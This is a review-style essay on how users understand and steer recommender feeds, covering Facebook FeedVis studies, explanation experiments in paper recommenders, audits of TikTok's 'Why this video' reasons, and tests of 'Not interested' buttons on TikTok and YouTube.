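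People given better information may still rely on folk theories instead of a correct account. The interface in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* had "seams", visible hints about how the algorithm works. According to *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), these helped people come up with several theories and compare them. This is an improvement for someone who has only one theory and so no reason to doubt it. But people also need feedback to find out which theory is right, and the News Feed gave them very little. Hamilton and colleagues listed some reasons: changed settings might take a while to have an effect, most changes in a feed came from outside the user's control, and Facebook kept updating the algorithm. Someone who liked a friend's photos on Monday and saw more of that friend on Thursday could not tell whether the likes had caused this or the friend had posted more.

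### What people did in the months after FeedVis

Two to six months after the interviews, Eslami and colleagues emailed the 40 participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were as satisfied with the News Feed as before, or more so. Some of them took it less personally when their posts got little response, because they now knew many friends had never seen the posts. The other six were less satisfied. They worried about what they might be missing and trusted the feed less.

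Twenty-one of the 30 said they had begun to manipulate what they saw. Thirteen had started using the News Feed settings, mostly to switch between "Top Stories", the ranked feed, and "Most Recent", which sorted posts by time. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends' posts. Some became more careful with likes because they had realised that a like could affect their feed, while others liked more posts to keep a friend in their feed. Three people used Facebook less, and one stopped altogether because she felt the company had lied to her.

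The researchers concluded that awareness had led people to engage more actively and feel more in control. The evidence on engagement is decent for a small study, but it is self-reported. The emailed question about use also gave liking more posts and switching to "Most Recent" as examples, and these are among the changes people reported. The evidence on control is weaker. The researchers asked whether people's satisfaction had changed and whether they had changed how they used Facebook, and invited further comments, but did not ask about control. One participant said they felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group.

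Whether people gained effective control probably depended on what they did. Someone who switched to "Most Recent" could check the times on the posts to see whether the setting worked, and someone who visited a friend's page could read posts that the feed had left out. Both actions almost certainly helped, but they did so by avoiding the ranking. People who liked a friend's posts to bring that friend back into the feed were trying to influence the ranking itself. They had no way to check the result, so any gain in control was less certain.

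FeedVis could have been used to test whether participants had effective control over their feeds. If a participant had started liking one friend's posts, a second session could have shown whether that friend's share of visible posts had risen from, say, 5% to 40%. The researchers would also have needed a comparison, such as similar friends whose posts the participant had not started liking. Rader and colleagues did not measure effective control either, since their experiment concerned beliefs. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) warned that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Participants in the FeedVis study saw more of the system, and many understood it better, but the study did not establish whether they could govern the feed.

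A more recent Facebook experiment came closer by measuring what users did. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, studied more than 3,000 American users for five weeks. In the 2025 version of the paper, they reported that a simple interface prompting users to actively choose their news sources made the mix of outlets they followed less partisan, and that the effect lasted. The interventions also brought this mix closer to users' stated preferences. This is firm evidence that users can act on their intentions when prompted to choose. However, it concerns only what users feed into the ranking, and the algorithm can still place posts from a newspaper they follow too low for them to see.

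### Facebook's feed since the two studies

The feed these people learned about no longer exists. According to *Using Paid and Free Facebook Methods to Recruit Australian Parents*, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new algorithm in January 2018, three months before Rader and colleagues published their experiment, that would show less public content from businesses, brands and media. *The news feed is not a black box* lists 52 ranking updates. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news became less visible on Facebook over that period. A general explanation of any one version would have needed repeated corrections to stay accurate.

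Facebook has also added explanations to the feed. In 2019 it introduced "Why am I seeing this post?", which The Week's *How does Facebook's News Feed work?* describes as a response to long-running scrutiny of its algorithms. As its name suggests, the feature explains posts that users can see, so it would not have helped the woman who thought she wasn't close to her friend. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies similar labels across platforms, and Facebook added topic controls in 2026.

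The 62.5% figure is from 2013, so it is weak evidence of awareness today. Users can also know that a filter exists without understanding it. In a later survey, Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, around half of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why the feed included certain posts and not others.

FeedVis's design would not work unchanged on the current feed. Its left column could list every candidate post because they all came from the user's friends, a few hundred people whose posts from one week fit on a long page. Facebook now also recommends posts from accounts that users don't follow, so there are far too many omitted posts to read. A modern version would need its own ranking to choose which of them to show.

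## Explaining one result or the whole system in research-paper recommenders

The two Facebook studies used different people, tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show whether users learn more from what happened to particular posts or from a general account of the feed. Radensky, Downey and colleagues, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, compared local and global explanations within one recommender.

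The study's system, Semantic Sanity, builds feeds of computer-science papers. A researcher starts a feed from a few papers on a topic, then likes or dislikes its suggestions. Researchers are good participants for such a study because they can judge whether a paper belongs in the feed. But this skill also lets them manage without explanations, so the study may have missed some of the benefit of explanations.

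### Terms for one paper and terms for the feed

Semantic Sanity scores papers with a linear model. The feed has a weight for each of 15,000 terms, which are single words or two-word phrases. Each paper has a value for each term, which is high when the paper uses the term often and most other papers don't. To score a paper, the system multiplies each term's weight by the paper's value for that term and adds up the results.

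The global explanation was a sidebar with the 80 terms most related to the feed and a search function for the rest. The local explanation opened when the user clicked a button under a paper, and showed two to four terms that had contributed strongly to that paper's score. In both, users could raise or lower a term's rating between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, then refresh the feed.

Suppose a feed of papers on misinformation has learned to favour those about the pandemic. The example below uses invented numbers, with each term's rating as its weight.

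| Term | Weight in the feed | Value in a paper on pandemic rumours | Value in a paper on election rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| covid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fake news | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| twitter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A two-term local explanation of the pandemic paper would be "covid, twitter", since these terms contribute 0.45 and 0.20 to its score. The user can see from this why the paper is in the feed. The global list would start with "covid", which may also help the user see why papers on election rumours are missing. A user who wants those papers could click the minus button next to "covid". Five clicks lower the pandemic paper's score to 0.52, which is still above the election paper's, and a sixth lowers it to 0.47, which is below it.

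Both explanations came directly from the model, so their fidelity was high. Radensky and colleagues gave up a little fidelity in the local explanations to vary the terms shown. The most accurate terms are often the same for many papers, which leaves users few to adjust, so the system chose terms partly at random.

### Thirty researchers improve a feed

In the exploratory study, 30 people who regularly read computer-science papers each had up to 15 minutes to make a feed on their own topic as relevant as possible. Fifteen did this twice, once with local explanations and once with global ones, in random order. The other 15 saw both kinds together. Afterwards, participants rated statements from 1 to 7.

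The type of explanation made no measurable difference to how well people felt they understood why the system had returned its papers or could anticipate future ones. It may have affected whether they knew how to correct the feed. People who saw both local and global explanations agreed more strongly than those who saw only one that they could say how they wanted the system to behave when the feed was not completely relevant. The two types did about equally well on their own.

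This result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers made more than twenty, so about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the explanations had no effect. Three passed. In two, having both explanations was better than having either one alone. In the third, people wanted less random variety in the local terms when they also had the global list. Both findings are plausible but need to be replicated.

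The statement about correcting the feed also measures confidence, which is closer to perceived control than to effective control. Radensky and colleagues asked participants to sort the final top ten papers by relevance, which might have shown who had steered the feed better. They left these data out because the result depended heavily on other factors, such as how many papers existed on a topic.

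In their comments, nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said the same of the global list. The layout may partly explain this, because the combined version put the local terms in the same sidebar as the global ones. Four participants used the global list to avoid unintended bias. One of them noticed that the feed favoured a particular author, and turned that term down to see more work by people they didn't often read. The explanation and the controls together supported this person's agency. Two participants found local explanations useful when an interesting paper surprised them, and one of these wanted to know how to get more like it.

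### A test with right answers

The controlled study, with another 30 researchers, replaced personal feeds with two that the team had prepared. Participants could open explanations and abstracts but could not change anything. They did two tasks that had correct answers.

In the first task, participants judged whether each of six recommendations was relevant and said how confident they were. Three of the six were irrelevant. The second task was a very short prediction test, with one question in which participants ranked three new papers as they thought the system would. All three suited the topic, but the system wrongly ranked one of them near the bottom. In the misinformation feed, that paper had nothing to do with the coronavirus.

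Neither task showed a significant difference between local explanations, global explanations and both together. People given both explanations had felt better able to say how the system should change in the first study, but not in this one. The researchers also asked participants to tell a software developer how to improve the feed, but discarded the answers because people had misunderstood the question.

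On the misinformation feed, people with both explanations took longer to spot irrelevant papers than people with either one alone, and longer to predict the ranking than people with only the global list. The other feed showed neither difference, and a follow-up with time limits did not confirm that any version helped more. A study with 15 people in each of two groups can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation, so a moderate advantage for either type could easily have gone unnoticed.

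### Explaining the profile and the recommendation

A recommender can also explain what it believes about the user. RIMA, a system built at the University of Duisburg-Essen, infers researchers' interests from their publications and explains both this profile (the input) and the recommendations (the output). Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Input or Output*, tested a version that recommended tweets. Each explanation had three levels of detail:

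- For the profile, the basic level gave the source of an interest, such as a publication. The next highlighted the interest in the text, and the most advanced used an example to show how the algorithm extracts interests.
- For a tweet, the basic level gave a similarity score and marked the matching interest. The next was a heatmap comparing the tweet's keywords with the user's interests, and the most advanced used an example to show how the algorithm compares them.

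Thirty-one people rated all six explanations. The table gives their average ratings, out of 5 for transparency and trust and out of 7 for satisfaction.

| Explanation | Transparency | Trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, basic | 3.97 | 3.52 | 5.29 |
| Profile, intermediate | 3.74 | 3.43 | 4.97 |
| Profile, advanced | 4.10 | 3.67 | 5.26 |
| Tweet, basic | 3.74 | 3.44 | 5.35 |
| Tweet, intermediate | 4.16 | 3.72 | 5.55 |
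| Tweet, advanced | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.97 |

More detail affected transparency and trust differently for the two kinds of explanation. The advanced level did best for the profile, and the heatmap did best for tweets. The differences were under half a point, and the advanced explanation of tweets was at a disadvantage because its example values were too small to read and it didn't use the participant's own data. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that describing an algorithm harms transparency. Satisfaction did not differ significantly.

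The explanations also did not differ in how able people felt to give feedback on the system's model of them, although some participants said the heatmap had helped them find errors that led to unwanted tweets. Users can feel able to tell a system what they want and still get poor recommendations. On average, participants gave 3.65 out of 5 to the statement that they felt in control of telling the recommender what they wanted, but only 2.81 to the statement that it knew their interests very well, and 14 of the 31 complained about the quality of the tweets.

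### What people wanted to open

*Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of RIMA that recommended papers. By default, users saw their top five interests and a brief reason for each recommendation. They could open further explanations with buttons marked "What-if?", "Why?" and "How?". "Why?" compared a paper's keywords with the user's interests, and "How?" explained the algorithm step by step.

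The researchers asked 14 participants, a mix of students and researchers, to look at every level, so the study records what people said they would use rather than what they opened unprompted. Most expected to use "What-if?" most often and "How?" at least once but not regularly. Several said they would open "Why?" when a recommendation was irrelevant, and others said they would use it to find new keywords or adjust their interests.

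Eight of the 14 participants said the "Why?" level helped them most in deciding whether a paper was relevant, while eight chose "How?" as the best for transparency. For trust, the two levels tied at six each. All 14 said that choosing the level of detail increased their satisfaction, but the study did not test a version without this choice. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023), a related study of RIMA with 12 people, also found that the right type of explanation depends on the user and the explanation's purpose.

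Unlike the other buttons, "What-if?" gives a prospective explanation. Users could add, remove or reweight an interest and see whether a paper would still be recommended. One participant said this had led them to the paper they wanted. The button is the part of RIMA most likely to increase effective control, but Guesmi and colleagues did not test whether it helped people steer their recommendations.

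### The same facts in pictures and in words

People may also rate an explanation highly because of how it looks. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual or Textual*, using a system that recommends videos and Wikipedia articles on concepts students have marked as not understood. They adapted RIMA's explanations but dropped the "How?" explanation, which most earlier users had found too technical or unnecessary. Each of the 54 participants tried one version with colours and charts and another with the same information in sentences.

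Trust averaged 5.64 out of 7 with the visual version and 5.28 with the text, and satisfaction averaged 4.21 and 4.01 out of 5. Both differences were statistically significant, but perceived transparency and control hardly differed. Since both versions gave the same facts, the extra trust came from the presentation. Ain and colleagues call this trust "appropriate", meaning people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. But they measured trust by questionnaire and did not test whether people rejected bad recommendations, so the charts may simply have been more persuasive, as were some of the reasons given for recommending films and books.

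The question about control measured whether people felt in control of "the level of information/details of the explanations", so someone could fully agree without being able to change any recommendations. Many participants said they felt in control because they could hover and click.

### Both scopes together, and who benefits

Larger experiments from the University of Amsterdam support combining local and global explanations. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which 277 people used a film recommender with a local explanation, a global one, a joint one or none. In a joint explanation, users might read that the system compares films with their profile and that a particular science-fiction film is a 75% match. The explanations were text, with or without illustrations, and an eye tracker recorded how long people looked at them.

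Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, reports that joint local and global explanations improved both self-reported and objectively measured understanding more than either kind alone. Local and global explanations did not differ. Joint explanations in plain text also raised trust modestly, but this gain disappeared when the researchers added illustrations. Ain and colleagues found that visuals increased trust, but their charts conveyed the explanation itself, while the film study added pictures to text that was already complete.

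People looked longer at joint explanations, and those who looked longer understood more. Wang concludes that attention is part of how explanations work. This is likely, but the experiment did not assign viewing times, and careful readers might have understood more anyway. A joint explanation also contains more information than a local or global one, so the advantage may come from the amount of information rather than the combination of scopes.

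In a second experiment, Wang tested joint text explanations of news recommendations on a broader sample of the Dutch population. The explanations improved understanding on average, but mostly among people who already knew more about AI, had better skills and viewed AI more positively. The others generally showed no measurable improvement. A separate survey had found that the groups with the least knowledge and skill were typically older and less educated. Results from Radensky's computer scientists and RIMA's academics are therefore a poor guide to how much an average user would learn.

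### Separating timing from scope

Semantic Sanity's local explanations were post-hoc, because they described papers already in the list. The global sidebar was largely proactive, because it showed the terms that would shape the next refresh and people could consult it while editing the feed. It also contained many more terms than the local explanations, which gave people more to adjust. If the sidebar had clearly helped people more, the cause could have been its timing, scope, length or extra controls.

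RIMA has the same problem. Its profile explanations cover the inputs to later recommendations, while its heatmap explains a tweet already on the screen. Wang lists timing as a dimension of explanation design but studied only scope and format. Ain and colleagues compared only formats.

An experiment on timing would change only when people read the explanation. The explanation could be one sentence about the misinformation feed: "This feed gives most weight to 'covid', then to 'fake news' and 'twitter'." One group would read it before the first list of papers appeared, another while looking through the list, and a third after finishing with it. A fourth group would never see it. Everyone would then get a second list, the same buttons, and five minutes to bring in papers about election rumours.

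The main measure would be how many more election papers reached the top 20. Assigning participants this goal avoids the differences between topics that led Radensky and colleagues to set aside their relevance ratings. Participants would also predict the effect of a click before starting and rate their control afterwards. If those who read the explanation early felt more in control but steered the recommendations no better, the early explanation would have given them a false sense of oversight. Repeating the experiment with a local reason for one paper would separate the effects of timing and scope, since a system can compute that reason before it displays the paper.

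The experiment would have to check that people read the sentence. Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2025) found in *f-RecX* that one in three textual explanations went unread. People who read the sentence most recently would also remember it best, so half of each group should do the task a day later, when this advantage will have faded. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 people in each, so four groups would need about 256 people.

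None of the studies above ran such an experiment. *Users' Reception of Product Recommendations* varied the timing of the recommendations themselves and found that shoppers paid most attention to early ones. Radensky and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted decisions by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which the timing and presentation of explanations affected how appropriate people's trust was. People preferred the settings that made their trust less appropriate. If users of recommenders are similar, asking them when they would like an explanation will not reveal when it helps them most.

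## The accuracy of TikTok's "Why this video" explanations

Semantic Sanity's explanations came from the model that ranked the papers, so users could rely on the terms they saw. People who use a commercial feed usually have only the company's word that a stated reason is the real one. The short-video app TikTok gives reasons for individual videos, and researchers have compared these reasons with the activity of the accounts that received them.

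### Two taps and a list of reasons

TikTok's For You feed plays one recommended video after another. In December 2022 the company announced a panel that explains why a video is there. The viewer opens the share menu, taps a question mark labelled "Why this video" and sees a list of reasons in a pop-up window. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) gives four kinds of reason:

- the viewer's own interactions, such as watching, liking, sharing, commenting or searching;
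- accounts that the viewer follows or that TikTok suggests;
- recent posts from the viewer's region;
- popular content in the region.

These are local, post-hoc explanations, although the last two kinds would fit many other viewers in the same region equally well. TikTok presented the panel as one of several tools that help people stay in control of their experience, and promised more detailed reasons later. Users can read the reasons in the panel, but the tools for customising recommendations are separate.

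Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for marketers, suggested that video creators could use TikTok's stated reasons to learn how to get into more feeds. This advice depends on the reasons being accurate. Pixel Envy's blog post *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* called the panel a limited step forward because such reasons are too vague to show why TikTok chose that specific video, a complaint about vagueness rather than accuracy.

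A false explanation can do more harm than a vague one. A viewer who reads that a video is popular in her region learns little, but she is unlikely to change her behavior because of it. If she reads that TikTok showed her the video because of her comments, she may stop commenting to avoid similar videos. If that explanation is false, she has stopped talking to other users for no benefit.

### Accounts with a known history

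Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked TikTok's explanations using sock-puppet accounts, so they knew exactly what each account had done. Asking users whether their explanations are correct would produce unreliable answers, because few people remember everything they have liked, shared or commented on. According to Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, some of the accounts did not engage with videos at all, while others liked, shared or followed.

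Mousavi and colleagues used the accounts to collect a large set of recommended videos, along with TikTok's explanations where the app offered them. They then assessed how accurate and comprehensive the explanations were by comparing them with the accounts' behaviour and the videos' metadata. Behaviour is the right check for reasons about the viewer, while metadata, such as a video's date and view count, can help check reasons about the video.

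Many explanations did not match the accounts' behaviour. One account had never posted a comment on TikTok, but "You commented on similar videos" appeared as a reason for 34% of the videos it received. This test is convincing because it doesn't depend on how TikTok ranks videos or what counts as "similar".

Comprehensiveness is harder to judge because nobody outside TikTok has the full list of influences on a recommendation. If an account has liked fifty football videos and the panel under the fifty-first lists only popularity, the panel is probably incomplete, but outsiders can't confirm it.

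The 34% figure applies to one sentence shown to one account, so it does not mean that a third of all TikTok's explanations are false. The sentence will be true more often for people who comment a lot, but it may be true only by coincidence. If TikTok attached it to a third of all videos regardless of who was watching, frequent commenters would still find it correct and have no reason to doubt it.

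How much a viewer can learn from the sentence depends on how much more often it appears when her comments helped bring up a video than when they didn't. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they helped bring up a particular video. Suppose the sentence appears on 34% of videos where comments played no part and 68% of videos where they did. Seeing it should raise her estimate to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.34), or about two in three. If both rates were 34%, her estimate should stay at one half. The audit measured the first rate, using an account whose comments could not have mattered. To measure the second, researchers would have to know which videos comments had helped bring up.

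The audit also found that explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Even if true, a reason given for every video cannot help a viewer tell why a particular one appeared. It is a global explanation, which TikTok could state once on a help page, where nobody would mistake it for information about any one video.

### Comments that nobody wrote

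The audit compared TikTok's explanations with outside records, without access to the system that produced the explanations. Several mechanisms could make the panel mention comments that an account never posted, and each would leave different evidence.

The panel's stock sentences may be too specific. TikTok's announcement groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching as one kind of reason. If the software that fills the panel receives only a record that some interaction counted, it may sometimes show the sentence for the wrong interaction. Accounts that like or share videos should then see the false sentence more often than accounts that do nothing.

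The explanation may also be an inaccurate summary of a real reason. A recommender may score a video highly because people with habits similar to the viewer's commented on it, or because it predicts that the viewer will comment. A designer who had to fit either reason into a few words might write "You commented on similar videos". If so, the explanation should appear mostly under videos that attract many comments.

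TikTok says it ranks videos by predicted scores, but a separate program may also generate the explanations, attaching a plausible reason to a video without examining how the video's score was calculated. In that case, false explanations need not follow any pattern in the account's activity or in the videos.

Finally, TikTok's records could list comments that the account never made, and the ranking might have used those comments. The explanation would then be false about the user but faithful to the ranking, so a false statement is very strong evidence of low fidelity but not quite proof. Researchers could check for this error by requesting the account's data, as European data protection law allows.

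Mosnar and colleagues made such requests for the bots in their own TikTok audit and found that, in some tests, the recommender may have ignored the bots' likes and follows. Following did not seem to work at all on TikTok's website, even for accounts that were not bots. A reason can therefore be true about the user and still have had no effect on the ranking. If an account has liked cooking videos, "you liked similar videos" will match its log whether or not TikTok counted the likes. Comparing explanations with behaviour, as Mousavi and colleagues did, probably misses some unfaithful explanations.

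TikTok may also give a personal reason for a video that it did not choose for personal reasons. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) analysed data from real users and automated accounts. According to Mosnar and colleagues, it found that the users' interests and interactions accounted for only around 30–50% of recommended videos. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose which features counted as a connection between videos and may have missed some. If it is roughly right, TikTok has no accurate personal reason to give for a large part of the feed.

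### Has the panel improved?

TikTok may have corrected the panel since the audit was published in May 2024. Later audits covered the feed and not the explanations, so they do not show whether it did.

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok's feed. Their bots went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, while a control account did the same. Boeker and Urman, who ran one of the original audits more than three years earlier, had found that following an account influenced recommendations most. In 2025, how long a bot watched a video had the most influence, though this comparison is uncertain if TikTok ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that findings from a single audit often hold only for a short time. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok's website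 had changed.

*ClipMind*, a later project that also involved Mousavi and Zannettou, used AI models to analyse the videos in TikTok feeds. Accounts that showed an interest in mainstream topics such as food and beauty care received more and more similar videos. The researchers found no evidence that the feed led accounts interested in war or mental health to extreme material. These results could help test an explanation such as "you watched similar videos", because they measure how the feed responds to an interest, but the project did not compare them with TikTok's explanations.

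If the influence of watching and following shifts within a few years, the panel's explanations need regular updates. A sentence about follows that was accurate in 2022 could become misleading even if its wording stayed the same.

TikTok's explanations of other features have also drawn criticism. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) examines the searches the app suggests while people watch videos. TikTok implies that these suggestions come from users and that it merely aggregates what people say about a video. The paper considers this explanation inadequate, and notes that TikTok tells video creators more about the safety rules for search than it tells ordinary users. This criticism is based on the company's documentation, so it is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than a count of false statements.

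### Labels and controls on six platforms

Other platforms also give reasons that users cannot check. Guo and Wei's *Behind the Feed* examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded 210 "cues", which are labels, explanations and controls that concern an automated decision. It noted where each cue appeared, what information it gave and what the user could do in response. More than half of the cues concerned ranking, and the rest concerned advertising or governance, which includes post moderation.

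| Subject of the cue | Number of cues | Shown beside the item | Offers a record to check | Offers a way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Governance | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Of the 114 ranking cues, 86% were meant to make the system easier to understand, but only eight came with a history, log or similar record, and only two with a way to contest the decision. The figures for advertising suggest that platforms partly choose to leave these features out. Guo and Wei attribute those figures in part to platforms' existing systems for disclosing ads, including searchable public ad libraries. Personal feeds have no such library, and publishing one would raise privacy problems, but a platform could show each user a private history of what it recommended and why.

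Most cues take some effort to reach. Users needed a median of two actions to reach an information panel or overflow menu, four to reach a settings page and five to reach documentation. TikTok's panel, at two taps, is therefore typical. Even so, viewers have to wonder about a video before they see any explanation, and the next video is one swipe away.

Across all 210 cues, 29% let users act on an item, for example by hiding it, and 11% let them change a preference. Of the cues that allowed some action, 86% did not state what the action would change or for how long. Users therefore have no stated result to compare with the feed afterwards, whether or not the control works.

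Guo and Wei counted interface elements, not how often people see them, so a label under every post counts the same as one inside a menu. They call the counts snapshots because apps change often and differ between accounts and regions. They also did not test whether the cues were accurate. A cue that offers no record may be accurate, and one "meant to make the system easier to understand" may confuse readers. The study does show that if the other five platforms gave false reasons, as TikTok did, their users would rarely have a record that could reveal it.

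### Satisfied and sceptical

In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) used vignettes (short descriptions of a situation) to have 120 people evaluate the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants rated how clear, understandable and actionable the explanations were, how satisfied they were with them, and how much they trusted or doubted them.

People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably. This knowledge mattered more than the explanation's platform or style. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms work. The researchers conclude that better interface design will not be enough, because people need some knowledge to interpret an explanation.

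That conclusion fits Wang's Dutch experiment, in which explanations of news recommendations mostly helped people who already knew more about AI. But Wang measured understanding, while Alam and colleagues measured opinions of the explanations. A knowledgeable person may learn more from "You commented on similar videos" because she knows that recommenders use comments as a signal, but that knowledge also makes the explanation more believable when it is false.

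The participants' scepticism would not protect them much either. They suspected that platforms leave things out of their explanations, but the TikTok audit found reasons that were untrue. Doubting every reason equally would not help them identify the false ones.

### What a viewer would need to catch a false reason

Someone who has never commented on TikTok can tell that "You commented on similar videos" is false, but most people can't check it so easily. Suppose a woman who has left forty comments over two years sees this reason under a video about sourdough bread. She remembers commenting on a cake recipe, so the explanation seems right. But it does not identify the comments or explain what makes two videos similar, so almost any comment she remembers could seem to confirm it. Even if she did comment on several baking videos, the panel does not show whether TikTok used those comments to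 recommend this one.

She would need evidence both that the reason is true and that it affected the ranking.

| Reason in the panel | Evidence that it is true | Evidence that it affected the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "You commented on similar videos" | The comments, their dates and what the videos have in common | Where this video would have ranked without the comments |
| "This video is popular in your country" | Its views in that country, compared with those of other videos | Where it would have ranked with average popularity |

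TikTok could easily supply much of the evidence that a reason is true. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* proposes explanations with counts, such as "In the past 50 videos, you liked 20 videos with the #sports". Users could check this against their own list of likes. Counts would also make some errors harder to make. A program that had to report the number of comments the silent account had posted would have found none, unless its records were wrong.

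TikTok's general descriptions of its ranking do not explain individual recommendations. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that the company interprets the "main parameters" it must disclose under EU law as "broad categories of signals". A viewer who knows that comments are one such category still cannot tell whether they influenced the recommendation of the sourdough video.

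Showing that a reason affected a ranking requires finding out what would have happened without it. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a method for scoring explanations this way and reports that its scores closely match human judgments. That match could spare designers expensive user studies, but it is weak evidence of fidelity, since participants in the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues could not reliably detect invented reasons. The method's logic is a better argument for it than its agreement with human judgments. A platform could run the test on its own model, but users would still have to trust it to report the result honestly.

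Outsiders can approximate the test with pairs of accounts. Suppose two accounts behave identically, except that one comments on baking videos. Of the next 250 videos, the commenting account receives 40 about baking and the other receives 25. This suggests that comments affect the feed, but feeds also vary by chance, so two accounts that do not comment may differ by 15 too. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of identical accounts to measure this variation. They also found that a different measure of personalisation, or a slightly different choice of topics, could change the result. An ordinary viewer has only one feed, so they cannot make this comparison.

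Professional auditors could check these explanations for viewers, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth in early audit reports on TikTok, YouTube and Meta under EU law. It recommends testing with simulated users, the method that exposed the false comment sentence. If auditors ran such tests regularly, they could publish how often each of TikTok's stock reasons is wrong, and viewers could then judge how much to rely on the one they see.

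## What "Not interested" buttons change on TikTok and YouTube

A viewer who learns why a video is in her feed may want fewer like it. TikTok and YouTube both offer a "Not interested" button for this, but if it doesn't work, she can't act on even an accurate explanation. Researchers have measured how much control such buttons actually give users by pressing them and counting what the platforms showed afterwards.

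### Cloned accounts on the TikTok app

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app, whereas earlier audits had mostly studied the website. To compare different behaviour fairly, they needed accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched, then sent the same messages from new accounts. In a check, these copies received about as many cooking videos as the original.

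In each run, an account first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each came to make up 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

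Copies of these accounts then signalled that they had lost interest, either implicitly, by skipping every video within two seconds, or explicitly, by watching each video on the topic and then marking it "Not interested". In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped (a 47.5% reduction) and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button (an 84.4% reduction). The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

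The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic. Pressing "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, and the other five showed no significant difference.

In the final phase, one account in each pair kept rejecting the topic while its twin went back to watching it. The researchers counted a "relapse" when the twin received significantly more videos on the topic.

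| Topic | Runs in which pressing beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

*Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, published by the researchers' university in Northeastern Global News, reported that rejected topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing the button. But those accounts had also started watching the topic again, which was a good sign that they wanted it. No account stopped pressing the button and then skipped the topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rejection wears off by itself. TikTok had not replied to the news site's request for comment by publication.

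Five runs per topic are also too few to establish that betting content returns less readily than cooking content. If it does, this may be because TikTok has less betting content to show and restricts some of it.

The accounts were far more persistent than most people would be, because they rejected every video they recognised as on the topic. They also had no other interests that the platforms could use to recommend different videos. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't dismiss users who say the button didn't work for them. The button can have a statistically significant effect and still do less than people expect.

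### A randomised button for YouTube's users

An older experiment on YouTube used real people. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?* in 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the watch history, or sent nothing.

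Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part in the study, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants compared rejected videos with later recommendations and judged whether each pair was too similar. According to Tubefilter (2022), a trade publication, 39% of pairs were too similar when the button sent no feedback, and 35% when it sent "Not interested". The button therefore prevented about a tenth of the unwanted recommendations.

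The assistants mostly rated pairs that Mozilla had selected with the help of a similarity model, so the 39% is not the share of people's feeds that rejected material filled. Across all pairs in the control group, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* put the equivalent rate at about 2.3%. The selection still allows a fair comparison between buttons.

YouTube objected to the study's standard of success. In The Hill's article *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, a YouTube spokeswoman said that users could block a video or channel, but that the controls did not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. Mozilla had acknowledged that one press need not suppress a topic permanently, but argued that people had no other tool for the purpose. YouTube's reply is a reasonable description of its design, but it doesn't help someone who pressed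 "Not interested" expecting the topic to go away.

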